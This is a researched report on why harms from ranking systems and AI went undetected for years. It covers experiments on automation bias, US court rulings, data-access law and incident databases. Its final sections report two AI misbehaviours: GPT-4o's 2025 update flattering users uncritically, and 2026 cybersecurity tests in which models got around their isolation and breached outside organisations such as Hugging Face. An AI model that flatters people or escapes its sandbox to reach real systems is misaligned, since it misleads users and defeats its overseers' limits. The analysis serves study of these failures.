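Outrage helps uncover harm if it leads people to complain, investigate or sue. The evidence that algorithms reduce this pressure is mixed. In one of Bigman and colleagues' studies, 155 employees of Norwegian technology companies were less outraged by a program's discrimination than by a person's. But their support for the company apologising, carrying out an internal audit and trying to hire more women didn't differ significantly between the two cases. This suggests that people can be less angry and still want an investigation, though a sample of that size could miss a modest difference. The gap in outrage was wider among employees who said they knew more about AI.

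In a different study, participants were angrier at a company that screened applicants with an algorithm than at one that used a human, at 24 points against 11, even before they learned of any discrimination. Learning of it raised their anger at the company with the algorithm by 41 points, compared with 49 for the other company. Their anger then averaged 65 points for the company with the algorithm and 60 for the one with the human, a difference that wasn't significant.

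The finding on liability is more troubling, although participants' answers may have been partly justified. The participants were asked about *intentional* discrimination, and intent is hard to establish for a program. American employment law also lets people challenge practices that have a discriminatory effect even if no one intended it, but the study didn't cover those claims.

Bonezzi and Ostinelli found the same difference among members of stigmatised groups, who are themselves at risk of discrimination. *Assumptions About Algorithms’ Capacity for Discrimination* reports that people were more interested in being assessed by an algorithm when they anticipated discrimination. *For Me or Against Me?* reports that people reacted less negatively to an unfavourable decision about themselves when it came from AI, because they thought it fairer. These attitudes could delay detection, since people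 who are harmed are often well placed to raise the alarm, as Foundem's founders were.

Sarial-Abi and Giannetti found a limit to this tolerance. Racial minorities, women and older people responded more negatively to a company when its algorithm seemed to sort people into social categories as humans do. The algorithm could give this impression by, for example, using postcodes as a proxy for race or learning from data that left a group out. But outsiders seldom have such details before somebody investigates.

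### Experiments in which people judged algorithms more harshly

Mok, Nanda and Anderson (2023), in *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy*, found the opposite of an outrage deficit. They showed 179 Americans the profiles of ten loan applicants, five men and five women. Each profile came with a prediction of whether the applicant would repay, which the researchers attributed to either a credit analyst or a statistical model. After each prediction, participants learned whether the applicant had repaid.

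Every participant saw four wrong predictions, all about people who had repaid. In the unbiased version, two of these people were men and two were women. In the biased version, all four were women, so the predictor rejected every woman who would have repaid and made no mistakes about men. Participants rated the model's predictions as less fair than the analyst's, although the predictions were identical, and biased errors tended to widen the gap. They judged a biased analyst about as favourably as an unbiased model.

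The studies differ in what participants saw. Bigman and colleagues described a pattern of discrimination in a few sentences, which left people to imagine why it had happened. Mok and colleagues let people watch the predictor make mistakes about individuals with names and credit histories. Their design is more like a 2015 experiment by Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues, in which participants could base their pay on either a statistical model's forecasts or a person's. Participants who had seen the model make forecasts, including some wrong ones, were less likely to choose it, even though it was more accurate than the person.

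People may therefore stop trusting an algorithm by default once they see it make errors. But many ranking systems hide the errors that would make people suspicious, so even people who are quick to lose faith in algorithms can trust one of these systems for years. The outcomes for loan applicants in the experiment were known, whereas a woman who never sees a job ad doesn't know that the platform made a prediction about her.

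Other results suggest that it matters what an algorithm is compared with. *Artificial fairness?* found that involving an algorithm made no overall difference to how unbiased people thought a police officer's decision was. Their judgments depended on whether the decision turned out well. In *People see more of their biases in algorithms*, participants saw more bias in an algorithm trained on their own decisions than in those decisions themselves, even when the two were the same. However, they saw as much bias in other people as in the algorithm, so the difference may have more to do with how people see themselves than with how they see machines. In *Artificial Intelligence Can’t Be Charmed*, participants thought AI would be more impartial in allocation decisions, but most still preferred a human.

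### Whether people check a machine's work

A more basic limitation of the experiments on outrage is that they did not test whether participants would detect discrimination themselves. Bigman and colleagues told participants that an audit had already found it, so the results show only how people respond once they know about it.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on automated output and discount evidence against it. It can lead someone to follow wrong advice from a machine (a commission error) or to miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it (an omission error).

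*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues on commission errors. Twenty-seven radiologists used a standard scale to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. Each image came with a suggested rating. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had supplied them. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

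| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The least experienced radiologists got about ten of the 12 misleading cases wrong, and even the most experienced got more than half wrong. Yet all of them were specialists who had the relevant evidence in front of them. The comparison is with correct suggestions rather than with no suggestions, so part of the drop in accuracy may come from losing useful help. The researchers also chose the errors, so the figures don't show how often a real product would mislead radiologists.

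Automation bias is much weaker in some settings. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US Military Academy with the general public in an identification task and measured automation bias rates below 10% in both groups. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The evidence was much weaker where experts did tasks like those in their own jobs. Many of the positive results came from online workers who had no stake in the answer and an incentive to finish quickly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that the size of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and whether users are accountable for mistakes.

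#### Trust, effort and missed errors

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested both laziness and trust as possible causes of automation bias. They surveyed Americans about their attitudes to AI and, a week later, invited them to what looked like an unrelated job. The 2,784 people who took part checked greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports, and could compare each figure with the table it came from.

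People who had expressed favourable attitudes to AI missed more of its errors than sceptics did. These attitudes predicted performance better than age, sex or any other demographic factor did. This is good evidence that a belief held before a test can be associated with weaker scrutiny. However, the researchers measured the belief rather than assigning it, so people who like AI may differ in other ways. The belief was also about AI in general, not specifically its impartiality.

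Participants also accepted more of the AI's mistakes when they had to correct each wrong figure they flagged. A bonus for accuracy made no consistent difference. An organisation that makes it tedious to report faults may therefore hear of fewer of them, whatever its staff believe about the algorithm.

Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024), in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, examined whether people notice discrimination without being told about it. In their study, 260 participants chose candidates for two jobs using scores that seemed to come from a hiring algorithm. For some participants, the scores were racially biased. When the researchers later asked directly, about 60% of this group had not noticed the bias. They had nevertheless changed more scores than people with unbiased ones, so some had corrected individual errors without recognising the pattern. Participants with more negative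 attitudes towards the people they were judging were more likely to miss the bias.

Of these experiments, this one is the closest to the problem staff faced at St George's, where application forms included a biased score. But Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach didn't include a group that received the same biased scores from a person. Perhaps 60% would have missed the bias then too, because patterns across many applicants are hard to see. To isolate the effect of presumed neutrality, an experiment would have to give people identical biased results, vary only whether they were told the results came from a person or an algorithm, and measure how many discovered the bias and how long they took.

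### "Neutral tools" in American courts

The presumption that algorithms are neutral has a counterpart in law. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. The service loses this protection if it is even partly responsible for creating or developing the information. Courts have therefore had to decide whether a system that selects and promotes posts helps develop them.

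The idea of neutral tools became influential through *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com*, which a federal appeals court decided in 2008. Roommates.com matched people with flatmates. It required users to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, and used the answers to decide which listings each user could see. The court held that Section 230 did not protect this, because the site had built the allegedly unlawful criteria into its own system. Section 230 did protect an open box in which users could write whatever they liked, and the court said that offering "neutral tools" did not amount to developing unlawful content. It gave an ordinary search engine as an example of a service that remained protected.

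The distinction made sense for a questionnaire. Anyone could read the questions and see that they asked about sex. It works less well for a system that learns from behaviour, since the system can produce the same filtering with no suspicious question in it. (Roommates.com eventually won. In 2012 the same court decided that the housing laws didn't cover the choice of a flatmate.)

In *Force v. Facebook* (2019), victims of Hamas attacks and relatives of victims argued that Facebook's algorithms had recommended the group's material and connected its supporters. An appeals court rejected the claims two to one. The majority reasoned that the algorithms matched content to users by objective factors that applied equally to any subject, "whether it concerns soccer, Picasso, or plumbers". The dissenting judge, Robert Katzmann, thought that when Facebook suggested a friend or a group, it sent its own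 message and built a network of people, which went beyond publishing what others had written.

The Supreme Court used a similar idea in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), though that case was not about Section 230. The family of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub accused Twitter, Google and Facebook of aiding the group. The Court unanimously rejected the claim. It said that the recommendation algorithms, as the complaint described them, appeared "agnostic as to the nature of the content" and matched any content with users likely to view it. In a companion case, *Gonzalez v. Google*, the Court declined to decide whether Section 230 covers recommendations.

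The Court could reasonably call the algorithms "agnostic" when deciding whether the companies had knowingly helped a particular attack, but the word describes a system's effects poorly. Facebook's "meaningful social interactions" formula also applied the same weights to posts on any subject, yet it favoured posts that started arguments.

#### Anderson v. TikTok and the rulings since

In 2021 ten-year-old Nylah Anderson died after copying a "blackout challenge" video, in which people choke themselves until they pass out. TikTok had recommended such a video to her. As Le and colleagues recount, a district court ruled in 2022 that Section 230 shielded the company, but an appeals court overturned the decision in 2024, reasoning that the algorithm was TikTok's own "expressive product".

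The appeals court borrowed this reasoning from *Moody v. NetChoice*, a Supreme Court decision from earlier that summer. The Supreme Court had said that when a platform compiles and arranges other people's posts according to its own standards, it is expressing itself, and the First Amendment protects that expression. The appeals court concluded that if recommendations are TikTok's own speech, they aren't information from somebody else, so Section 230 doesn't apply. It suggested that the answer might have been different if the girl had searched for the video.

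In *Moody*, the Supreme Court expressly did not address feeds that respond only to users' behaviour and follow no content standards of their own. A feed that ranks purely by predicted engagement might be one of these. Companies have an incentive to describe the same system as a neutral conduit when someone sues them over its results and as editorial expression when a government tries to regulate it.

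Other courts have not followed *Anderson*. In February 2025 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of a suit by the daughter of a pastor murdered in the 2015 Charleston church shooting, who argued that Facebook's algorithm had helped to radicalise the killer. The court treated arranging and promoting posts as ordinary publishing work, whether a person or an algorithm does it. In July 2025 a New York appeals court voted three to two to dismiss claims against social media platforms over the racist shooting at a Buffalo supermarket. The majority thought Section 230 protected the platforms if the recommendations were other people's content, and the First Amendment protected them if the recommendations were their own. Such reasoning doesn't depend on the algorithm being neutral, since even an openly biased publisher would be protected.

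### How an early dismissal keeps documents secret

An American civil suit begins with a complaint, which sets out what the plaintiff believes happened. The defendant can ask at once for the case to be dismissed, and the judge then assumes the factual allegations are true and decides only whether the law provides a remedy. If the case survives, the parties generally enter discovery, in which each can demand the other's internal documents and question its employees under oath.

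Courts often deliberately apply Section 230 before discovery. The court in *Roommates.com* wrote that the law protects websites "from having to fight costly and protracted legal battles", as well as from liability. There is good reason for this, because a small website that hosts millions of comments couldn't survive if every offended reader could force it to hand over its email.

A judge can call an algorithm neutral without seeing any evidence of what it does. In *Force* and *Taamneh*, the courts relied on the complaints' descriptions of the algorithms. The plaintiffs had never seen the weights, the logs or the results of internal tests, so they could describe the systems only in general terms. A general description makes a system sound as if it treats everything alike. Internal records might have shown otherwise, but the plaintiffs could not get them without first winning the argument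 that the records were needed to support.

A lawsuit can force companies to provide evidence if even one claim survives dismissal. In November 2023 the federal judge overseeing the consolidated suits over harm to young social media users ruled that Section 230 barred claims about algorithms that promote addictive use. She let other claims go ahead, including some about weak parental controls and age checks, so the companies had to provide evidence. Similar suits later produced the verdicts against Meta and YouTube. Evidence from discovery doesn't automatically become public, since courts often keep the documents confidential until a trial or a successful request to unseal them.

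Section 230 can't explain every delay. It didn't stop Haugen from leaking documents or researchers from buying ads, and it has nothing to do with a hospital's risk score or a medical school's admissions program. The plaintiffs in *Taamneh* would have lost even without it. Where it did end a suit, nobody knows what, if anything, discovery would have uncovered.

The evidence that presumed neutrality delayed the discovery of real harms is therefore indirect. In experiments, people judge a disparity less harshly when they think a program caused it, and those who favour AI catch fewer of its errors. The court rulings show how calling a system neutral can help keep its records closed. Neither the experiments nor the rulings include a harm that people demonstrably found later because they trusted the system.

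## How long detection took, and what explains the delay

Outsiders had evidence of some of these harms within months and of others only after many years. A question mark in the table means that the date is a guess or that accounts of it differ, so any lag calculated from it is equally uncertain.

| Case | Harm began | Insiders noticed | Outsiders had evidence | Operator changed the system | Internal lag | Public lag | Who found it, and how |
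|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| St George's admissions | 1982? | 1984 | Late 1986 | 1988? | 2 years? | 4 years? | Staff, by altering one applicant's details |
| Airline screens | 1978? | At the start | By 1982 | November 1984 | None | Up to 4 years? | Travel agents and rivals, by reading the screens |
| Google Shopping | January 2008 | At the start | 2010 (partial), June 2017 (full) | September 2017 | None | 2 years (partial), 9 years 5 months (full) | Rivals and a researcher, by searching; regulators, from company records |
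| Health-risk score | By 2013 | No earlier than outsiders? | October 2019 | Unknown | Unknown | 6 years or more? | Researchers, from hospital records |
| Facebook ad delivery | Unknown | Unknown | 2019 | January 2023 (housing ads) | Unknown | Unknown | Researchers, with paired ads |
| Twitter's political skew | 2016? | Unknown | October 2021 | No known change | Unknown | 5 years? | Twitter's researchers, with a holdout group |
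| Twitter's photo cropping | 2018 | After September 2020? | September 2020 | May 2021 | Over 2 years? | Over 2 years? | Users, by posting test photos |
| Facebook's "meaningful social interactions" | January 2018 | Summer 2018 | September 2021 | 2020 (partly) | 6 months | 3 years 8 months | Staff, from surveys and logs; then a leak |
| Facebook's demotion fault | October 2021 | October 2021 | March 2022? | March 2022 | Almost none | 5 to 6 months | Engineers, from routine monitoring; then a leak |
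| Meta's scam ads | Unknown | By 2022 | November 2025 (full scale) | Still in dispute | Unknown | 3 years or more? | Staff, from internal estimates; then a leak |
| Instagram and teenagers | Unknown | By 2021 | 2021 | August 2026 (agreed) | Unknown | Unknown | Staff research; then a leak |
| England's exam grades | 13 August 2020 | Before release | 13 August 2020 | 17 August 2020 | None | None | Students and teachers, by comparing grades |

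The table omits YouTube's alleged rabbit hole because nobody has established whether the recommender caused this harm before 2019, let alone when it began. It includes Twitter's political skew, although some people wouldn't call that a harm.

Public detection took about two years or longer in every case where the delay can be estimated, except for the exam grades and the demotion fault, which was a malfunction.

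### England's exam grades

In 2020 the pandemic forced England to cancel its school exams. Teachers instead estimated a grade for each student and ranked the students in each subject. Ofqual, the exams regulator, expected the estimates to be too generous, so it used an algorithm to adjust them. The algorithm gave each school a spread of grades based mainly on its results in earlier years, then assigned those grades in the teachers' rank order. A brilliant student could therefore miss out on a top grade because their school had rarely got any. Very small classes kept their teachers' estimates, which helped private schools because they had more such classes.

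Students received their A-level results, which decide university places, on 13 August. The algorithm had lowered about 39% of the teachers' grades. Students protested, and four days later the government let them keep whichever grade was higher.

Ministers had defended the results as robust, but this did not delay detection, because everyone received a result on the same day and knew who was responsible for it. Schools also had the teachers' estimate for each student, so anyone who got a lower grade than their teachers had estimated could find out, whereas people who are never shown a job ad have nothing to compare.

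Comparing the algorithm's grades with the teachers' showed that they differed, but not which were wrong. The teachers' grades were more generous than those of any earlier year, so some of the reductions were probably right. Ofqual had also tested its method on past results and knew before the release that many individual grades would be wrong. The case differs from the others in several ways, including how much the students had to lose, so the effect of having a comparison can't be isolated. But it suggests that official assurances of fairness matter less when people can easily check them.

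### Where presumed neutrality fits

If people presume an algorithm is neutral, we would expect them not to make a simple comparison even when they have the data. The health-risk score fits this pattern best, but the gender skew in Facebook's ad delivery and the first two years at St George's also fit it.

A belief in neutrality can't explain most of the other delays. In nine of the 12 cases, people inside the organisation knew about the problem before outsiders had evidence of it, but kept quiet. The exceptions are the health-risk score and the photo cropping, where outsiders seem to have found the problem first, and ad delivery, where nobody has established what Facebook knew.

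Nine out of 12 is probably too high for harms in general, because leaks and lawsuits tend to concern things that insiders knew. But even in the cases that fit, the evidence is circumstantial. Nobody asked the hospital's managers in 2015 whether they thought the score was impartial or whether they simply cared about costs.

### Outputs that nobody else sees

Personalised systems have no public output. Each person sees only their own feed or ads, and a skew shows up only when you compare what different people see. This helps explain why Twitter's users didn't detect its political skew, and why someone who clicked on a scam ad couldn't tell that Meta was now showing them more scams than it showed other people.

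The difficulty of comparing personal results explains less of the delay over photo cropping, since everyone saw the same previews and the bias still went unreported for about two years. It does not explain the delay over Google Shopping, where rivals could see the results page but not why they ranked where they did. Exam grades are also personal, but students could compare them because they were all on one scale.

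When outputs are private, somebody has to collect enough of them to distinguish a skew from chance. Suppose a researcher runs two ads and wants to know whether one reaches a larger share of men. The number of people needed for each ad is roughly:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the true shares of men in the two audiences. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the researcher an 80% chance of detecting a real difference.

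55% against 45%: 7.84 × 0.495 ÷ 0.01 ≈ 390 people per ad

51% against 49%: 7.84 × 0.4998 ÷ 0.0004 ≈ 9,800 people per ad

The second gap is a fifth the size of the first, so detecting it takes 25 times as many people. The observations must also be independent, so showing an ad ten times to one man doesn't count as reaching ten men.

Ad buyers can easily reach such numbers, as the 2019 study of Facebook's delivery did. Volunteers are much harder to find. The YouTube study that used a browser extension had 1,181 participants, which would make two groups of about 590. With one observation per person, that is enough to detect a ten-point difference but far too few to detect a two-point one, and a single user could detect neither.

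### Averages and missing demographic data

The operator has all the observations it needs, but it may look only at the average. Suppose a change to a feed makes 5% of users lose 20% on some measure of well-being, while everyone else gains 2%. If all users start from the same level, the average changes by:

0.05 × (−20%) + 0.95 × 2% = −1% + 1.9% = +0.9%

The company would record an improvement even though one user in 20 had lost a fifth of their well-being. The average wouldn't fall until more than 9% of users lost that much.

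Breaking the figures down by group can expose the harm. If everyone who loses belongs to a group that makes up 10% of users, then half of that group loses 20% and the other half gains 2%, so the group's average falls by 9%. But the company can calculate this only if it knows who belongs to the group.

Neither St George's application form nor Facebook's reports to advertisers recorded race. But Facebook did report gender to every advertiser, and the hospital had recorded its patients' race, so missing data doesn't explain the delay in detecting gender bias in Facebook's ad delivery or racial bias in the health-risk score.

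This explanation partly overlaps with presumed neutrality. An organisation that leaves race off its forms can say it treats everyone alike, but it then can't check whether outcomes differ by race. There are other good reasons not to collect such data, including privacy, so its absence isn't evidence that anyone presumed the system was fair.

### Incentives to stay silent

Commercial incentives explain the airline screens. They also fit Facebook's handling of scam ads and its slow response to warnings about its "meaningful social interactions" formula. The manager who suppressed a complaint at St George's had a personal incentive rather than a commercial one. The health-risk score fits this explanation poorly, because its maker helped test a remedy once researchers contacted it.

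In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) measured how much companies disclose when the law gives them a reason to. American securities law requires listed companies to tell investors about risks that a reasonable investor would consider important. The researchers compared 1,901 incidents in which a listed company's AI had caused harm with the company's filings before and after each incident. Companies had reported only 33 of the incidents (1.7%) themselves.

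That figure doesn't prove concealment. The filings are for investors, and a single incident seldom matters to the finances of a company as large as Google's parent, Alphabet. Companies may also have reported some incidents elsewhere. The kind of harm omitted is more telling. The filings mentioned the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for only 2% of harms to public information, democratic processes or the distribution of power. In one omitted case, from November 2024, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%.

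To check that this wasn't chance, Allmendinger and colleagues shuffled the types of harm among each company's incidents in the same year. Companies had warned of the relevant risk before 29% of the social harms in the shuffled data, compared with 1% in the real data. The researchers suggest that social harms cost companies little because they rarely give any one person a claim against the company. But the researchers couldn't observe these costs directly, and companies may not have warned of some risks that did matter financially.

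Requiring a company to look for harm doesn't guarantee that it will act. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess each year the risks they create. In *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), published on 3 December, the European Commission says Meta identified the risk of scam ads on Facebook and Instagram, but that the risk remained largely unchanged over the company's first four annual reports. The finding is provisional, and Meta can still contest it.

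### Barriers to access

Lack of access could explain the delay in cases where the crucial evidence was internal, such as Facebook's weights, Twitter's holdout group and Google's search records. It doesn't explain the delay in detecting the photo cropping or the gender skew in ad delivery, which outsiders could test with the access they already had.

#### American computer law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 makes it a crime to access a computer "without authorization" or to exceed one's authorised access. Most websites' terms forbid fake accounts, and many forbid automated data collection. A prosecutor could therefore argue that researchers who used simulated accounts lacked authorisation and had committed a crime.

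In 2016 four academics and a news publisher challenged the law. They included Christian Sandvig, who had studied the airline screens, and Alan Mislove, who later worked on the 2019 study of Facebook's ads. The academics wanted to test hiring websites for discrimination by creating fictitious job seekers and employers. In March 2020, in *Sandvig v. Barr*, a federal judge in Washington held that breaking a website's terms was not in itself a crime under the Act. He dismissed the case because the Act did not criminalize the researchers' plans. The Supreme Court also read the Act narrowly the following year, in *Van Buren v. United States*.

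It is hard to say how much the law delayed detection, because studies that researchers were too nervous to run leave no record. Some researchers used simulated accounts long before 2020 despite the risk. The rulings dealt only with this Act, so a platform can still close a researcher's account or sue for breach of contract.

#### Facebook and the Ad Observatory

In August 2021, Facebook disabled the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying its political ads, which also cut off their access to its official research tools. Volunteers for their project, the Ad Observatory, had installed a browser extension that copied the political ads Facebook showed them, along with Facebook's explanation of why they were seeing each one. The volunteers had agreed to this, but Facebook had told the team to stop in October 2020, shortly before the presidential election.

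Facebook argued that the extension broke its rules on automated data collection and gathered information about people who hadn't consented. The researchers replied that those people were advertisers, whose ads were already public. Facebook also cited a privacy order from the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency. The agency responded that the order didn't prevent Facebook from making exceptions for research in the public interest.

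Facebook had reason to be concerned about privacy, since it had paid a $5 billion penalty in 2019 over its handling of users' data. But it was also the subject of the study, and it could decide whether the study continued.

#### The loss of research tools

Platforms had also offered some access voluntarily, but later withdrew it. In *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, Boutopoulou (2026) writes that X ended free data access for academics in 2023 and that Meta closed CrowdTangle in 2024. CrowdTangle let journalists and researchers follow how public posts spread on Facebook and Instagram. Meta now offers approved researchers a replacement, the Meta Content Library.

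These closures can't explain most of the delays in the table, because outsiders already had evidence of every harm except the full scale of the scam ads. Any effect the closures have will be on harms that are still undiscovered.

#### The European right to data

The Digital Services Act makes access a legal duty. Its strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines that reach 10% of the EU's population each month (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). A breach can cost a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

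*What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) describes two ways researchers can get data under Article 40 of the Act, if they are studying risks to the EU and have no commercial interest. Since 2023, platforms have had to provide data that is publicly accessible on their sites. Since October 2025, researchers have also been able to apply through national regulators for internal data.

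Platforms' internal data could shorten the longest lags, because it might include their own experiments, such as Twitter's comparison with its holdout group. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) contains notes on a September conference talk by Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute. According to the notes, regulators put each application for this data through several rounds of questions and had not yet approved any.

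In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, including €40 million for obstructing researchers' access to public data. For the first five months after the duty to provide access took effect, X had no defined process for assessing applications and granted none. In May 2024 it accepted 4.7% of applications. It told the Commission that three employees worked on them part-time. X cited data protection when it turned away researchers from outside the EU, yet it sold equivalent data to anyone who paid $5,000 a month.

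The Commission also ruled that X couldn't use its terms to forbid qualified researchers from scraping public data. X has since promised to change the terms, provide free access and process applications faster. The Commission accepted this plan in July 2026 and gave X six months to carry it out, although the board of national regulators had called it "overall inadequate". X is fighting the fine in court, and Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case* reports that the US government will join the challenge.

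Action against other platforms has moved more slowly. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025) accused both companies of failing to give researchers adequate access to public data. It also criticised how Meta let users report illegal content and appeal against moderation decisions. Meta has now made binding promises on reporting and appeals, but the Commission's *Commission accepts Meta's commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*, dated 30 November 2026, mentions none on researchers' access to data.

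Even approved researchers may receive incomplete data. Bekavac and Palmieri (2026), in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, describe an audit of Meta's and TikTok's research tools. During the 2024 American and 2025 German elections, the auditors used simulated accounts to record everything that Instagram's Explore page and TikTok's main feed delivered. They then requested the same posts through the official tools.

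Meta's tool left out 49% of the Instagram posts because it covered only accounts with enough followers. On TikTok, 18–23% of posts became unavailable within weeks, often because they had broken the platform's rules, and the rate was about twice as high for political posts. TikTok's tool supplied only 32 of the 186 data fields that TikTok sent to a user's browser. The fields missing from the two tools were largely records of the platforms' own actions, such as moderation labels and signs that a platform had demoted a post.

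A researcher who relied on these tools would therefore be least likely to see removed or demoted posts, which matter most for judging how a platform handles harm. The auditors could measure the gaps only because they had also collected data without permission, so an official tool is a poor substitute for independent collection if nobody can check it.

### The harms missing from the table

A table of detected harms understates how long detection takes, because it leaves out the harms that nobody has found. Suppose ten harms began in 2016, and that five come to light after two years and five after 20. A table compiled in 2026 would contain only the first five and give an average lag of two years, when the true average is 11. The understatement is worse for recent harms, since one that began in 2024 can appear in the table only if somebody found it within about two years.

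The table is also biased toward long lags, because outsiders seldom hear about a problem that a company catches in testing or fixes the next morning, whereas a scandal that lasted nine years attracts books and court cases. The lags in the table therefore don't show the average for all faults. But among harms that reach the public and don't set off an alarm, those with the longest lags are the most likely to be missing from the table.

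Public databases of AI incidents, which collect mainly news reports, have the same gaps on a larger scale. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) points out that a raw count mixes three quantities:

Recorded incidents = number of uses × harms per use × share of harms that someone reports

If the count of reported harms doubles, the systems may be used twice as much, they may cause harm twice as often, or people may report twice as large a share of the harm. A count of zero may mean that nobody reports that kind of harm. *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) gives hiring as an example. Nearly all large American companies use software to handle job applications, but nobody knows how many decisions it influences, so a handful of lawsuits can't be turned into a rate.

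The share of incidents that someone reports depends heavily on whether victims know what happened to them. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) analysed 202 privacy and ethics incidents and found that victims and the general public disclosed the most, while AI developers and the organisations using their systems seldom disclosed any. The share also depends on who happens to be collecting reports. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found that seven contributors had submitted more than 70% of the entries in the AI Incident Database, one of the main collections, and that one person had submitted 23%.

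*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) acknowledges that some harms fit the format badly. A recommender might harm thousands of people too slightly for anyone to observe the effect in a single person. Start dates can also be hard to establish. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities accused families of fraud with the help of a discriminatory algorithm, but it is unclear when they began using the faulty part of the system. Of the 1,901 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues studied, 865 had no known start date, so nobody can calculate a detection lag for them.

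Self-driving cars offer a rare chance to compare such a database with a fuller record, because California requires companies testing them to report every collision within ten days. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared these reports with the AI Incident Database from January 2019 to February 2025. The database never listed more than four incidents in a month, while companies in California reported as many as 22 collisions in a month. The database listed no incidents in 54% of months, although California recorded at least one collision every month.

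The two series barely rose and fell together, with a correlation of 0.12, where 1 is a perfect match. Abraham and colleagues also used each series to classify every month into one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion". The classifications agreed in 15.3% of months, against 9.7% expected by chance. Allowing for late reports barely improved the match, so the main problem was incidents that never reached the database.

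Self-driving incidents that were reported took an average of 170 days to report. A car crash has a time, a place and usually a witness, so harms without these presumably take longer to report. California's reporting rule works because a company can hardly fail to notice a collision. A similar rule for ranking systems would also have to require companies to measure skew, since they can't report skew they haven't looked for.

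## Incident reports on AI systems and agents: what was noticed late, and why

Companies that build AI chatbots and agents have published reports on some of their own failures, and these failures are dated more precisely than those of most ranking systems. An AI agent is a system that uses tools to work on a task over many steps with little human input. The companies have an interest in how the reports make them look, but they also admit things that outsiders could hardly have found out.

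### The ChatGPT update that flattered people

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the update made it sycophantic. According to VentureBeat (2025), the model uncritically praised almost any idea, including delusional and destructive ones. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a fuller explanation. During training, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and high-scoring answers become more likely. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks that this and other changes together weakened its main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

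Suppose the main signal gives a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while user ratings give them 0.5 and 0.8.

Ratings count for 20%: candid 0.74, flattering 0.64

Ratings count for 50%: candid 0.65, flattering 0.70

The order flips when ratings count for 40%. As with the weight on replies in X's feed, somebody has to choose the number.

Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, though their complaints were more about tone and style than sycophancy. The company had no launch test for sycophancy, although its published rules for the model had a section against it, as a former OpenAI safety researcher told Fortune (2025). Managers chose the favourable figures over the testers' misgivings, a decision OpenAI later called wrong.

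The user trial was a poor test because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up ratings that training had rewarded. A model that had learned to win approval was likely to pass. St George's had a similar problem when it tested its admissions program against the assessors the program imitated.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday the company knew something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day. OpenAI therefore took three days to notice the problem, unless the testers' unease before the release counts as noticing.

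Facebook's staff took about six months to notice that the "meaningful social interactions" metric was making feeds worse. ChatGPT's users could notice a change more easily because they could read whole answers and remember how the chatbot had behaved the week before, though they might have missed a slower change. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", so part of the problem may predate the update and have no known starting date. Willison (2025) quotes the company's admission that it "focused too much on short-term feedback", which is how proxies usually go wrong.

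### Security tests that reached real companies

Between July and September 2026, four developers disclosed that their models had entered outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Developers run these tests before release to find out what a model can do, usually with some safeguards switched off. In a typical exercise, the model has to retrieve information hidden on a fictional company's machines.

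The dates in the table come mainly from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and two Anthropic publications, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (published in September). Anthropic makes the Claude models, and Hugging Face is a platform where people share AI models and data.

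| Incident | Began | Developer noticed | Outsiders had evidence | Internal lag | Public lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: agents get around their isolation | 12 May | Late May (one team) | 21 July | About 2 weeks | 10 weeks |
| OpenAI: breach of Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | 16 July | 9 days | 5 days |
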